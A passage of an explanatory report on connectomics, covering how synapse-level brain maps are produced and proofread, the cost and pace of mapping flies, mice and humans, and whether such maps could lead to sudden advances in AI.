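# Brain mapping and the prospect of sudden breakthroughs in artificial intelligence

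## What connectomics is and how it could affect AI

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that makes connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Most people who make connectomes want to understand brains and their disorders, but some also expect the maps to improve artificial intelligence. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Viren Jain and Jeff Lichtman (2026) call the brain "the only existing proof" that intelligence can be general, robust and energy-efficient at once, and they expect its circuit diagrams to inspire new AI architectures and algorithms. Jain leads the connectomics team at Google, and Lichtman is a Harvard neurobiologist who also makes connectomes. A stronger version of the hope is that someone will work out how the brain learns, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual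 work people can, will follow soon after.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals through another branching fibre called an axon. Neurons signal to each other at contact points called synapses. Many neurons connect with thousands of others, often far away, and a human brain has trillions of synapses.

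Some synapses excite the receiving neuron, making it more likely to fire, while others inhibit it. The strength of either effect varies between synapses and is called the synaptic weight. Learning changes these weights. Practising the piano, for example, strengthens some connections and weakens others. The learning rule is the procedure by which experience produces these changes.

Olaf Sporns and Patric Hagmann each introduced the word "connectome" in 2005, modeling it on "genome", according to *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*. *The Human Connectome* (Sporns and colleagues, 2005) represents the connections among the brain's N elements as a square matrix A, with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver. The entry a_ij is 1 if element i connects to element j, and 0 if researchers have confirmed that it does not. Each connection also has entries for its strength, sign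 (excitatory or inhibitory), delay and so on. For the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, A has 302 × 302 = 91,204 entries, nearly all of them 0 because the animal has only about 5,000 chemical synapses.

Current maps are good at showing which neurons are connected but poor at showing the other properties that affect how they behave. Jain and Lichtman point out that a purely anatomical map leaves out most of the chemistry: the chemical messengers and receptors at each synapse, and the ion channels that make a neuron more or less excitable. It also misses the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave without changing their wiring.

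### Maps of synapses and maps of regions

The elements of a connectome need not be neurons. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* describes three scales that Sporns and colleagues proposed. The microscopic scale has a resolution of microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and shows individual neurons and synapses. The mesoscopic scale, at hundreds of microns, shows local circuits. The macroscopic scale, at millimetres, shows whole brain regions and the pathways between them.

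Macroscale maps come mostly from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of living people. One form of MRI measures how water diffuses through brain tissue, and software uses this to estimate the paths of large fibre bundles. Another measures blood oxygen, and researchers call regions "functionally connected" if their levels rise and fall together. Neither method can show individual neurons. To confirm a synapse, researchers need an electron microscope, which requires dead tissue cut into very thin slices.

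A macroscale map shows a cubic millimetre of brain as roughly one dot. When researchers reconstructed a cubic millimetre of human cortex from electron microscope images, the data came to 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes, and Jain and Lichtman estimate that the sample was one-millionth of a human brain. Because macroscale maps are this coarse, the US government's Human Connectome Project, which began in 2009, could chart whole human brains, while the complete nervous systems that researchers have mapped at the level of synapses belong to far smaller animals. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented one of the latest of these maps in September 2026. The hopes for AI rest on synapse-level maps, and "connectome" without a qualifier means a map of this kind.

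### How an artificial network learns

Researchers modelled artificial neural networks loosely on this picture of the brain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number, its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by that connection's weight, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. The weights are usually random at first, so the network's answers are worthless. To train the network, developers give it an example, measure how wrong its output is with a single number, the loss, and then change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The standard algorithm for computing all those derivatives at once is backpropagation. Developers of the largest models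 repeat these steps over billions or trillions of examples.

The architecture, which people choose before training, specifies which units exist and which of them may connect. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture that picks out the relevant parts of an input with a mechanism called "attention". The weights are the numbers that training produces, and the learning rule is the formula that updates them. Anyone who downloads a finished model gets the architecture and the weights, but the files need not include the learning rule.

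In a brain, the division between architecture and training is less clean. Learning adjusts the strength of synapses, but it also grows new ones and removes old ones, so an adult animal's wiring is partly inherited and partly the result of training. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likened having a connectome to seeing the weights of a trained network. His guest, Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, noted that even a map with the molecules marked on it is not the same as having the synaptic weights. The two remarks are compatible, because a connectome contains much of what learning produced but lacks the numbers needed to run it. The learning rule can only be inferred from it.

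### Three routes from a connectome to AI

The most direct use of a connectome is to copy the wiring into an artificial network and ignore everything else about the brain. In the simplest version of such a connectome-constrained network, engineers create one unit per mapped neuron, allow connections only where the matrix A has a 1, and train the weights of those connections on a task in the usual way. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) uses the male fly's wiring to train one network to add numbers and another to handle a simple language of relations. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses fly wiring in a controller that steers a simulated fly body as it walks and turns. Success at a task does not by itself show that the fly's wiring was worth copying, because a network of the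 same size with scrambled wiring might learn the task equally well.

Other researchers are more interested in the brain's learning rule than in any particular circuit. People seem to learn from far less data than language models need. If the brain's learning rule explains this, engineers who knew the rule could run it on ordinary chips, in a network with no anatomical resemblance to a brain. If that system reached general intelligence, it would be brain-like AGI, which means AGI that runs learning algorithms similar to the brain's, whether its makers copied them or reinvented them.

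Marblestone wants to describe the brain as engineers describe their own networks, by its architecture, learning algorithm, initial weights and cost functions (the brain's counterparts of the loss). Marblestone suspects that the cost functions matter most and that AI research has neglected them. Evolution may have built many specific ones, for different brain areas and stages of development. A map would not show these things directly. In the conversation with Patel, Marblestone treated a connectome as "a huge number of additional constraints" on existing theories, such as whether the brain does something like backpropagation or its synapses change according to local information only. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) expects less, because he thinks that mapping the cortex mostly measures trained parameters and gives only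 indirect information about the algorithm that trained them.

Whole brain emulation would, in theory, run a particular brain as software without the search for principles. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them because it has the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Building an emulation requires recordings of the living brain's activity, a map of its structure after death, and a computer model that combines the two and controls some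 kind of body. The report lists inferring function from structure among the unsolved problems.

These routes differ considerably in how much of the brain must be known. Copying can start from just the ones and zeros that record which neurons connect, which is why it is already under way with flies. Emulation also needs the strengths of the connections and probably much of the chemistry, for every part of the brain being emulated, but a faithful emulation of a human brain would be a general intelligence without any further invention. The search for the learning rule may not need a complete map, but it does need an idea that ties the data together, which microscopy alone can't provide.

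### What "at any time" could mean

The claim that a breakthrough could come at any time conflates sudden advances in mapping technology, in understanding the brain and in AI capability. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

A jump in mapping would be, say, a method that traces neurons at a hundredth of the cost. This is the easiest of the three jumps to imagine happening with little warning. Byrnes observes that obtaining a connectome breaks down into narrow technical questions about microscopes, sample preparation and image processing, which engineers can solve one by one, while turning a connectome into a running brain involves unknowns on which experts have no consensus.

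The roundworm is the best available test of whether mapping a brain leads to understanding it. The worm's first connectome, published in 1986, took a decade of manual work. In 2021 another group finished eight worm connectomes after two years of work, forty times the earlier rate. Yet Jain and Lichtman concede that the original plan, to explain the worm's genes, development, wiring and behaviour together in one account, remains out of reach. The worm shows that a complete map does not automatically bring understanding, even with only 302 neurons and decades of study. One animal is weak evidence for a general law, though, and Byrnes suspects that a human brain might be easier to emulate than the worm's in some ways.

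Understanding the brain, in turn, does not necessarily advance AI. Patel suggested to Marblestone that, ever since AI adopted the idea of the neuron, researchers have tended to find methods that work in machines first and their counterparts in the brain later. One example is temporal difference learning, a method of learning from the difference between successive predictions of reward. Richard Sutton invented it independently of the brain research, and dopamine seems to serve part of the same function. Finding that match taught neuroscientists a good deal, but AI researchers already had the method. AI capabilities can also improve suddenly without brain maps. Engineers built the transformer without one, and Jain and Lichtman now propose searching the cortex for something that resembles its attention mechanism.

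So a mapping breakthrough does not imply an AI breakthrough unless the map yields understanding and that understanding includes something engineers lack. Copying the brain's wiring is a partial exception, since it might improve a network without anybody knowing why, but experiments would have to show whether it does. Timing also matters. Marblestone told Patel that connectomics would have little practical relevance in a scenario like "AI 2027", a forecast in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Marblestone expected that to take closer to ten years.

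A sudden breakthrough is a large gain in AI capability that arrives within about a year and that earlier trends gave little sign of. Progress that forecasters had already predicted does not qualify, however large or fast it is. Neither does a surprising laboratory discovery that takes ten years to become a working system. "At any time" is therefore a weaker claim than "suddenly", because nobody can predict the date of a discovery, but there may still be years of notice between the discovery and any AI that depends on it.

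### The chain of steps

The full version of the hope, in which a map leads to the learning rule and the learning rule to AGI, depends on four steps:

1. **From tissue to map.** Researchers have to image a brain, trace its neurons and find its synapses with few enough errors, at a price that allows brains much larger than a fly's.
2. **From map to working model.** The wiring, together with measured or estimated synaptic weights, has to predict what the living brain does.
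3. **From model to learning rule.** Somebody has to work out how experience changes the weights, which a good model of a circuit's present behaviour may not reveal.
4. **From learning rule to AI.** The rule has to beat the methods that engineers have by then, rather than the ones they had when the mapping began.

The chance that such a chain succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps. If each of four steps had a 70% chance of success by some date, given success in the steps before it, the whole chain would have a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 70% is only an illustration, and some approaches skip steps. People who copy the wiring can go straight from the map to a test in AI. Emulation ends with the working model, provided that people can build one without first discovering the learning rule, but Byrnes doubts that they can.

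## How a brain is mapped synapse by synapse

Mapping a brain takes about eight steps. A laboratory preserves and stains the brain, slices it, photographs the slices with an electron microscope and lines up the pictures. Software then traces each cell through the stack and finds the synapses. People correct the software's mistakes and finally sort the neurons into types. Slicing destroys the brain, so mistakes in the early steps are permanent. People can fix later mistakes, but there are so many that, for a mouse brain, fixing them would probably cost more than all the other steps together.

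### From a brain to a stack of images

Brain tissue decays quickly after death. To prevent this, technicians pump fixatives such as formaldehyde through the animal's blood vessels. The fixatives bind proteins together and hold every cell in place. Technicians then soak the brain in osmium, a heavy metal that sticks to cell membranes and scatters electrons, and embed it in resin. This produces a hard block in which the outline of every cell is visible under an electron microscope. Large samples are difficult to stain evenly because the metal has to diffuse in from the surface. The middle may stay pale, and software can't follow a membrane that doesn't show. *The mind of a mouse*, a 2020 proposal for mapping a whole mouse brain, lists uniform staining of nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue among the hurdles.

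Each image has to show only a very thin layer, since tissue above or below would blur it. Jain and Lichtman describe two ways to do this. In the "section then image" approach, a machine cuts the block into slices a thousandth as thick as a hair and collects them on flexible tape. In block-face imaging, the microscope photographs the top of the uncut block, a blade or an ion beam removes that layer, and the microscope then photographs the surface underneath.

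With slices on tape, a laboratory can use several microscopes at once and retake a bad image. But slices wrinkle, tear and sometimes go missing. Block-face images need much less straightening because the block stays in place, but a layer cannot be imaged again once it has been removed. Ion beams can also remove thinner layers than a knife can. The ion-beam images of the male fly used in *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) have voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that measure 8 nanometres in every direction. Sliced tissue typically gives voxels of about 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres, so detail is finer within a slice than from one slice to the next. Tracing the finest branches requires voxels of a few tens of nanometres or less, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), so 40 nanometres is close to the limit.

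The microscope produces separate pictures, 21 million of them for the female fly brain that the FlyWire consortium finished mapping in 2024, according to the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2026). Alignment software combines them into a single three-dimensional image by shifting and stretching them until each cell outline meets its continuation on the next slice. Thin axons are the most vulnerable to alignment errors. Some are less than 100 nanometres across, so a small misalignment puts the end of one axon next to the beginning of its neighbour. When Lindsey, Zheng and colleagues (2019) traced neurons through a sliced fly brain in *Automated Reconstruction of a Serial-Section EM Drosophila Brain with Flood-Filling Networks*, they had to realign the images locally because the overall alignment wasn't good enough.

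### Tracing the neurons

Segmentation, the automated step that decides which pixels belong to the same cell, turns this grey image into separate objects. Older programs first looked for boundaries and then grouped the pixels that no boundary separated. A flood-filling network does both at once, for one cell at a time. *Flood-Filling Networks* (2016) introduced the method, and Jain and Januszewski (2018), in *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude*, give a plainer account of it. It works like this:

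1. The program picks a seed, a voxel that probably lies inside some cell.
2. It cuts out a small block of the image around the seed. The network receives the brightness of each voxel in the block, plus a mask that holds the current probability that each voxel belongs to the same cell as the seed. At the start the mask is almost empty.
3. The network, a deep stack of layers that combine neighbouring voxels, returns an updated mask for the block.
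4. The program writes that mask onto a canvas covering the whole volume.
5. It moves the block to a place where the cell seems to continue and runs the network again, with whatever the canvas already holds there as the new mask.
6. When there is nowhere left to go, the voxels with a high enough probability become one object, and the program picks a new seed among the voxels that no object has claimed.

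The network takes the mask as input again at every round, so it can use the shape it has already filled when the next stretch of membrane is faint. But an early mistake can spread. If the fill leaks through a gap in a membrane, it may fill the neighbouring cell too.

Jain and Januszewski measure accuracy by "expected run length", the distance one can follow a random neuron from a random point before the segmentation goes wrong. On a piece of songbird brain, they report accuracy roughly ten times better than that of earlier deep learning methods.

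The remaining mistakes are merge errors, which join two cells, and split errors, which break one cell into pieces. Suppose that neurons P and Q each receive signals from 1,000 neurons and send signals to another 1,000, with no partners in common. There are then 2 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 2 million two-step routes through these cells. If the software misses a membrane at just one spot, it can merge P and Q. The map then shows one neuron with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, and therefore 4 million routes, half of which don't exist. If the software instead splits a twig with ten synapses off P, the map loses only those ten connections. But a split where the axon leaves the cell body removes all 1,000 of P's outputs.

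Merges are usually also harder to repair, because somebody has to work out where one cell ends and the other begins, whereas a suspected split needs only a yes or no on whether two pieces belong together. *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* reports favoring extra splits over extra merges throughout training for this reason. The common practice is to start with far too many pieces, so that hardly any contain two cells, and then join them in a second step called agglomeration. The male fly's segmentation had about 90 million pieces for some 166,000 neurons, or more than 500 per neuron.

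Google's latest system, PATHFINDER, is better at joining pieces. Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues explain in *MoGen* (2026) that it searches through combinations of possible joins and checks the resulting shapes with SHAPE, a classifier trained to distinguish real stretches of axon from false ones. The false examples in the training data are made by joining two unrelated pieces. This lets PATHFINDER catch errors that look fine close up, where the membrane is unclear, but produce a shape that no neuron has.

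SHAPE needs examples that people have proofread, and these are scarce. MoGen makes artificial ones by moving a random cloud of 8,192 points, step by step, into the shape of a neuron fragment. Rieger and colleagues used it to replace 10% of the false shapes in SHAPE's training data, since a badly made false shape is still a valid example of a false one. They left the real shapes alone because badly made replacements would train the classifier to accept false shapes as real. Errors in the finished axons fell from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre, a 4.4% reduction. When artificial shapes made up half of the false examples, SHAPE scored slightly worse than it had with none.

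### Synapses, corrections and cell types

Other networks search the images for synapses, which appear as a dark thickening where two cells meet, with a cluster of small round vesicles on the sending side. The networks list the sender and receiver for each synapse they find. They can miss a synapse, report one that isn't there or get the direction backwards. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various networks judge single slices. In mouse cortex, the best small network built for the task was right about 96% of the time, both on whether a synapse was present and on its direction. In the fly it scored 86% on presence and 83% on direction, though it had far fewer fly examples to learn from. People who use the maps can reduce the effect of these errors by ignoring pairs of neurons that share only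 one or two synapses, but this also removes some real connections.

The next step is proofreading. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that this took 44 person-years for the male fly, with 29 experts working over three years. FlyWire took about three million corrections, according to Li and colleagues. Huang and colleagues work at the Janelia Research Campus, where the male fly map was made by much the same methods. They divide proofreading into three kinds of task. In "cleaving", a proofreader looks for neurons with odd shapes and cuts false merges apart. In "focused proofreading", the software flags a possible join at a particular spot and the proofreader accepts or rejects it. In "orphan linking", the proofreader works out where a loose fragment belongs, which takes longer because the connection could be anywhere along its surface.

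Teams aim for a certain level of completeness rather than correcting every error. Completeness is the percentage of synapses for which the sending and receiving neurons are both identified, so a "complete" connectome may contain every neuron and still lack many of the synapses.

Huang and colleagues trained a network on past proofreading decisions to see how much of this work it could do. About 20% of the joins proposed in focused proofreading are correct. The network could find 90% of the correct joins while 90% of the joins it picked were correct, so it picked about 20% of all those proposed. A proofreader who checks only those can find 90% of the correct joins with about 20% of the effort. The team also ran the network on about a million orphans that nobody would otherwise have looked at, and accepted 200,000 joins without a human check. At about 200 orphans per person per day, this saved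 about four person-years of work. The joins raised completeness by only 1.3 percentage points, and up to 6,000 of them could be wrong at the error rate the team allowed for, which was just under 3%.

The last step is cell typing, which sorts neurons into kinds. Sven Dorkenwald, who helped lead FlyWire, told the McGovern Institute that without it a connectome "would look like white noise at first". Researchers can usually identify a whole neuron from its shape and connections. But most of the cells visible in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain are incomplete, and mislabelling a fragment introduces an error into every statistic about that type. Dorkenwald's program SegCLR identifies fragments from their shape and from internal details, such as vesicles and mitochondria, that people find hard to interpret.

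### How big the job is

A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres. A voxel of 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres has a volume of 640 cubic nanometres, so a cubic millimetre holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ voxels, or 1.6 petabytes at one byte each. The human cortex sample came to a similar 1.4 petabytes. At 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would need 700 petabytes. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites an estimate of 500 petabytes for a mouse brain, from a 2023 report by the research charity Wellcome, and *The mind of a mouse* gives about 1,000. A human brain, with a million times the volume of the sample, would need 1.4 million petabytes.

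The labour is harder to estimate. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) equates MoGen's 4.4% with 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain. An appendix to the MoGen paper shows how Rieger and colleagues calculated this. They started from 300,000 person-years, which they cite as the lower estimate in the Wellcome report, divided it by 84 to allow for PATHFINDER, and took 4.4% of the resulting 3,600 or so person-years, which assumes that savings are proportional to errors. The 157 therefore can't be used to estimate the total workload independently, because dividing it by 0.044 only recovers the 3,600 used to calculate it.

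Both inputs are uncertain. The summary of Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* gives about 100,000 person-years, which would reduce the total to 1,200 person-years and MoGen's saving to 52. The factor of 84 is an upper figure and comes from axons in a single sample of mouse cortex.

A rough check based on the error rate suggests that 3,600 person-years may be too low. Rieger and colleagues note that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of wire. If "several" means four, then 0.76 errors per millimetre comes to 3 million errors per cubic millimetre and 1.5 billion for the brain. To correct them all in 3,600 person-years, each proofreader would have to fix about 1,700 a day, or one every 17 seconds. At the 200 a day that Huang and colleagues assume for orphans, the job would take 30,000 person-years. Many corrections would be quicker than those for orphans, and proofreaders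 would leave a lot of small fragments alone, so the true figure could easily lie between the two.

The table scales these figures by volume. The microscope time comes from Wellcome's plan for the mouse, which, according to Asimov Press, would run 20 electron microscopes for five years.

| | Cubic millimetre | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.4 petabytes | 700 petabytes | 1.4 million petabytes |
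| Microscope time | 0.2 years | 100 years | 200,000 years |
| Proofreading with PATHFINDER, at Google's estimate | 7 person-years | 3,600 person-years | 7 million person-years |

### Alternatives to electron microscopy

Ordinary light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, but they can't resolve synapses at their natural size. Expansion microscopy solves this by embedding the tissue in a gel that swells in water and expands the tissue evenly. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes a version called LICONN, with voxels as small as 9.7 × 9.7 × 13 nanometres of original tissue, which is fine enough for flood-filling networks to trace the neurons. Fluorescent labels can also mark particular molecules in the same sample, which electron microscopy mostly misses. However, the fully proofread volume in that study was about 84,000 cubic micrometres,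 and a mouse brain is roughly six million times larger. Swelling also increases the volume to be imaged, since tissue that becomes ten times longer in each direction takes up 1,000 times the space.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, wants to use expansion microscopy to eliminate most proofreading. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, describes the organisation's method, PRISM, which genetically engineers each neuron to produce a random combination of protein tags. The tags act as a barcode that runs through the whole cell. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same cell, even if the membrane between them is unclear. If the barcode changes partway along an axon, the software has probably merged two cells.

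The pilot used 18 tags, which allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so each barcode would occur in about 270 neurons even if all combinations were equally common. Matching shapes and positions would rule out most of these, but giving 99% of the neurons a unique barcode would take about 33 tags. Payne predicted a whole mouse connectome within five years and a hundredfold fall in cost. This may be optimistic, because the prediction came in an announcement that was also meant to attract partners. Only living neurons can make the tags, so the method can't be used on donated human brains.

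Connectome-seq maps connections by sequencing RNA, so there is no need to trace neurons through images. Viruses make the neurons produce RNA barcodes, which attach to proteins on either side of the synapse. Researchers then break up the tissue, isolate the synapses and sequence the barcodes in each. Two barcodes in one synapse mean that those two neurons were connected. Sequencing is a mature and fairly cheap technology. However, the method can only find neurons that the virus reached, some synapses are lost in the process, and two synapses that stick together can produce a false connection. It also loses the shape of the neurons and the size of the synapses, which is one of the few clues to synaptic weight that an image offers.

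Other groups want to keep using stained tissue but photograph it faster. A scanning electron microscope builds its picture point by point, whereas in photoemission imaging, ultraviolet light knocks electrons out of a whole patch of the sample at once and a camera records them together. Jain and Lichtman mention a related idea that uses X-rays. X-rays can also pass through an uncut block, as in a hospital CT scan, so no slices are lost, but researchers have resolved synapses this way only in small samples. All of these methods would make imaging faster or safer but leave the proofreading roughly as it is.

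### The bottleneck

Proofreading is the current bottleneck. According to Asimov Press, Wellcome estimates that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Payne's version of the estimates adds about $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. Payne says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total, but these figures put it between 86% and 95%. Mapping even a fruit fly brain still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026).

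Software that repairs merges and splits on its own, reliably enough that people need to check only rare cases, is the single advance that would remove this obstacle. If it dealt correctly with 99% of the 1.5 billion errors estimated above, 15 million would remain, which would take 300 person-years to fix at 200 a day. PATHFINDER may already provide much of this improvement. Reducing the proofreading cost of $7–21 billion by a factor of 84 would bring it to $83–250 million, less than the cost of computing and no more than that of imaging. But nobody has yet shown that the factor of 84 holds for a whole brain.

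General-purpose AI models can't do the job without further training. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which newer models have since replaced, images with a possible merge or split and no examples to learn from. The models were right 57% to 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders in *ConnectomeBench2*, and a single network trained on them matched human accuracy at correcting splits and recognising merges. But recognising a merge is easier than cutting it apart correctly. Li and colleagues' best open model, trained on the same data, scored 95% on splits and 91% on merges. At that accuracy, it would still make tens of millions of wrong decisions in a mouse brain if nobody checked the doubtful ones.

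Accuracy also drops on unfamiliar tissue. Li and colleagues trained several networks on smaller sets of mouse and fly examples and tested them on human tissue. The best conventional network recognised merges 67% of the time and the best general-purpose model 77%. This is a bigger problem for a brain that nobody has mapped before than for the mouse, which already has plenty of training data.

Software of this kind could arrive with little warning, because the training data exists and the problem is narrow. Even then, twenty microscopes would need five years to image a mouse brain, and Wellcome and Dorkenwald both suggest the whole project would take 10 to 15 years. With perfect proofreading software, imaging a human brain would still take 200,000 years of microscope time, or 20,000 microscopes running for a decade. Payne estimates that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would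 cost over $1 billion. At the same price per byte, storing a human brain's would cost about $2 trillion. A human map therefore also needs much faster imaging, and software that can process the images as they arrive and discard most of them.

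## What has been mapped and how fast mapping is advancing

By late 2026 researchers had complete synapse-level maps of only a few small invertebrates: the roundworm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly and its larva, and the larva of a marine worm. Among vertebrates, the map of the larval zebrafish is closest to completion. The only maps from mammals are of tissue samples, the largest of which are about a cubic millimetre.

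### The main maps

Most of the figures in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues, Januszewski and Jain and the paper summaries in Google Research's *Neural mapping*.

| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | 302 | about 5,000 | Whole nervous system, combined from several worms |
| Half of a female fly's central brain | 2020 | 25,000 | 21 million | Proofread |
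| Eight more worms | 2021 | roughly half of the worm's neurons in each | rises with age | Whole brains, one worm per map |
| Fly larva | 2023 | about 3,000 | about 550,000 | Whole brain |
| Female fly brain | 2024 | 139,255 | over 50 million | Whole brain, proofread |
| Human cortex sample (H01) | 2021, paper in 2024 | about 16,000 | about 150 million | A millionth of the brain, 104 neurons fully proofread |
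| Mouse cortex sample (MICrONS) | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | 0.2% of the brain, a small fraction of neurons proofread |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,691 | 125 million | Whole central nervous system, proofread |
| Larval zebrafish | unfinished | about 100,000 | no final count | Several whole brains imaged, proofreading under way |

The worm is the only animal with many maps to compare. By comparing them, researchers found that even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses. Januszewski and Jain note that flies now have a complete map of the brain and nerve cord for each sex, since another team recently released the female one. Researchers who compared the male map with earlier female ones found 7,205 cell types that look the same in both sexes, 114 that differ and 331 that occur in only one sex, according to Google Research.

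The synapse counts are harder to compare. The male fly map has about 20% more neurons than the 2024 female map, mainly because it includes the nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord), but it has two and a half times as many synapses. Because so few cell types differ between the sexes, biology is unlikely to explain much of that gap. Sharper images and different synapse-detection software probably explain more.

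The male fly map is the largest so far by number of neurons, but the MICrONS sample, from the visual cortex of one mouse, has four times as many synapses. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the project, which took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. Before the brain was sliced, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched short videos. Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, said the data were unique because a single experiment captured both structure and function (Princeton University, 2025). But software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

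H01 has even less proofreading. Surgeons removed the tissue from an epilepsy patient's temporal cortex to reach the source of the seizures. It contains about 57,000 cells, most of them glia, the brain's supporting cells. It is very useful for studying what human neurons look like and how they connect locally, but it is too small a fragment to trace a signal from the eye to a decision, because the path would leave the mapped tissue within a millimetre.

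The larval zebrafish is a vertebrate whose whole brain is small enough to map with current methods. In 2022 a team published images of an entire larval brain and used them to reconstruct a network of 208 neurons involved in seeing motion. Software has since segmented other whole larval brains, and Google and Harvard are working towards a fully proofread map. They have also released a preliminary dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, that combines whole-brain activity and wiring from the same fish. A finished zebrafish map would be a bigger scientific advance than a third or fourth fly map, although it would not break the fly's record for the number of neurons mapped.

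### Mouse projects and their funding

The main public programme for mapping the mouse brain is NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS, which began in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. Two set out to map about 10 cubic millimetres each, ten times the MICrONS volume and roughly 2% of a mouse brain. Harvard leads one, a $33 million effort with Google and several universities to reconstruct part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, leads the other. It received about $6.1 million for its first year to image parts of a loop that connects the cortex with deeper regions involved in choosing actions.

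Public funding has been unreliable. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes in NIH's priorities seem to have hit the Harvard project in early 2025, though the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH support. The programme has not ended, and NIH describes it as an anticipated ten-year programme in *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, a reissued call for proposals with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027.

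In Britain, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, where Sydney Brenner's group mapped the first worm, wants to return to the field. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a plan that covers the fly, more complex insects, vertebrates and the parts of the mouse brain below the cortex that link sensation to movement. Its main instrument would be the country's first multibeam scanning electron microscope, which collects data much faster than an ordinary one by scanning the sample with many beams at once.

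E11 Bio uses barcoding. Its PRISM pilot covered about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, or a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as single-colour labelling did. Payne aims to increase the imaged volume about tenfold every year. At that rate, it would take 4.7 years to reach a whole mouse brain, which is 50,000 times larger than the pilot volume. This is consistent with Payne's forecast of a whole mouse connectome by the end of 2029. PRISM would have to reach about a cubic millimetre by the end of 2026 to be on schedule, which provides an early test of the forecast.

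Wellcome's 2023 report is still the usual reference for mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. Asimov Press gives the report's upper time estimate as 17 years, and its *Barcoding Brains* summarises the whole estimate as about 15 years and $10 billion. If PATHFINDER really cuts proofreading by a factor of 84, imaging, computing and proofreading together would cost about $1.1–1.35 billion. The first five years of BRAIN CONNECTS funding would cover less than a seventh of that, even if all 11 projects worked on the same brain.

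The number of microscopes needed to image a whole mouse brain is also uncertain. The Allen Institute plans to use two 91-beam microscopes for five years to image up to 10 cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of them. Scaling the Allen Institute's plan by volume gives about 90, so they presumably assume that each microscope will get faster or spend less time idle.

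None of these projects includes a whole human brain. Forrest Collman, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute who worked on MICrONS, told The New York Times (2025) that some of the barriers to mapping a mouse brain were starting to fall, but that the human brain "right now feels like outside the range of what is possible".

### The growth rate

One way to estimate when larger brains will be mapped is to extrapolate the growth in the number of neurons in the largest complete map. If that number grows from N₁ to N₂ in t years, its doubling time is t / log₂(N₂/N₁).

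The worm map of 1986 had 302 neurons and the male fly map of 2026 has 166,691, which is 552 times as many. That makes 9.1 doublings in 40 years, or one every 4.4 years. Starting instead from the 25,000 neurons of the half fly brain in 2020, there were 2.7 doublings in six years, or one every 2.2 years. (The half brain is not a complete map, but it is the natural starting point for modern, largely automated reconstruction.)

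A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, which is another 8.7 doublings. At the faster rate this would take 19 years. A human brain has 86 billion, or 19 doublings from the fly, which would take 42 years. Other pairs of maps give very different dates:

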